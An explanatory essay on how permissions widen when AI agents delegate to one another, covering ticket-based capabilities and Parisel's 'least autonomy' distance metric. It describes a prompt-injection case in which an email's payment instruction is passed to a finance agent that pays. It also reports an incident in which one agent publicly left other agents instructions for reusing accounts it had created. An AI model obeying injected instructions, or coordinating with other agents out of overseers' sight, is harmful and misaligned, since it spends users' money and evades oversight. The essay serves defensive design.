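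### Authority that grows when agents share work

Narrow permissions can also become broad when one agent delegates to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a malicious instruction to make a payment. The main agent passes the payment request to a finance agent but leaves out the rule that the task is read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential and makes the payment.

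Suppose a user asks an agent only for a summary, and a stranger's email contains a request for payment. The main agent has no payment tool, but it can pass the request to a finance agent that has one. Both agents may have permissions that suit their usual jobs. The bank can check the finance agent's credential, but it can't see that the user asked only for a summary or that the payment request came from a stranger's email.

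The failure here is mostly in how least privilege was applied. The user's request gave no authority to pay, so the main agent had none to pass on. In one remedy, which builds on Hardy's capabilities, each agent passes on a ticket that allows less than its own, such as one for reading invoices for this task until 3 pm. The payment service checks the ticket.

Surapani and colleagues report several proposals of this kind, most of them at an early stage. There is still no settled way to describe a task so that software can enforce the limits and users can understand them. A ticket for "finance work" would give the second agent too much freedom, but one for a single exact action would prevent it from adapting when the task changes.

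A permission that is appropriate at the first step of a task may also be excessive by the fiftieth, when several agents have handled the work and the user may have changed the request. An expiry time helps, but a token can still outlast the task or expire while the agent needs it.

### Least autonomy

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that a company should assess the risks of its agents together, including what each agent can do through others it can influence, instead of reviewing each one's permissions separately. For example, an agent without access to a secret file might still be able to approve another agent's access, or write instructions that the other agent will read.

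Parisel arranges a company's systems as a tree, with the whole company at the top, departments below it and individual folders or services below those. The distance between two resources depends on the smallest part of the company that contains both:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is how many levels below the top the smallest part of the company shared by two folders is, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the data. Two folders in the finance department share a department one level below the top. With F = 1, their distance is 2⁻³ = 0.125. A finance folder and an engineering folder share only the company itself, so D is 0 and their distance is 0.5.

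Suppose a mail agent reads suppliers' emails and writes to the finance department's invoice folder. A second agent reads that folder and engineering's design files, and can send files to suppliers. The first agent can influence the second through the invoice folder. To measure how far that influence could reach, the method takes the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write to and anything the second can read. In this example, that distance is 0.5, between the invoice folder and the design files.

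If the company has set its threshold at 0.4, the method draws an arrow from the mail agent to the second agent. It then counts anything the second agent is permitted to do as something the mail agent might cause. This reveals a risk that neither agent's list of permissions shows on its own. A supplier's email could lead the mail agent to write something in the folder that causes the second agent to send out the designs.

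The company could then separate the folders, require approval before files leave, or split the second agent's job. Parisel presents least autonomy as an addition to least privilege, but these remedies mostly apply least privilege to a group of agents. This suggests that companies should keep the principle but review access in larger units than they have been.

In the AISI incident, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. A review of only the direct connections between agents would have missed this route, because the agents communicated through a public website. Parisel's method could represent it only if the company included the website among the resources its agents can read and write.

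The method shows only that influence is possible, and it can produce many warnings. It treats any two agents that can exchange messages as able to influence each other, even if one normally gives orders and the other obeys. In a company where one agent coordinates all the others, a low threshold could connect nearly everything. A higher threshold would produce fewer warnings but could miss a serious risk between two resources in the same department.

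Distance also does not measure how harmful an action is. The distance between reading an invoice and deleting it is zero because both actions concern the same resource. The method's arrows connect only different agents, so there would be none for a single household assistant that can both read a stranger's email and pay from the user's bank account.
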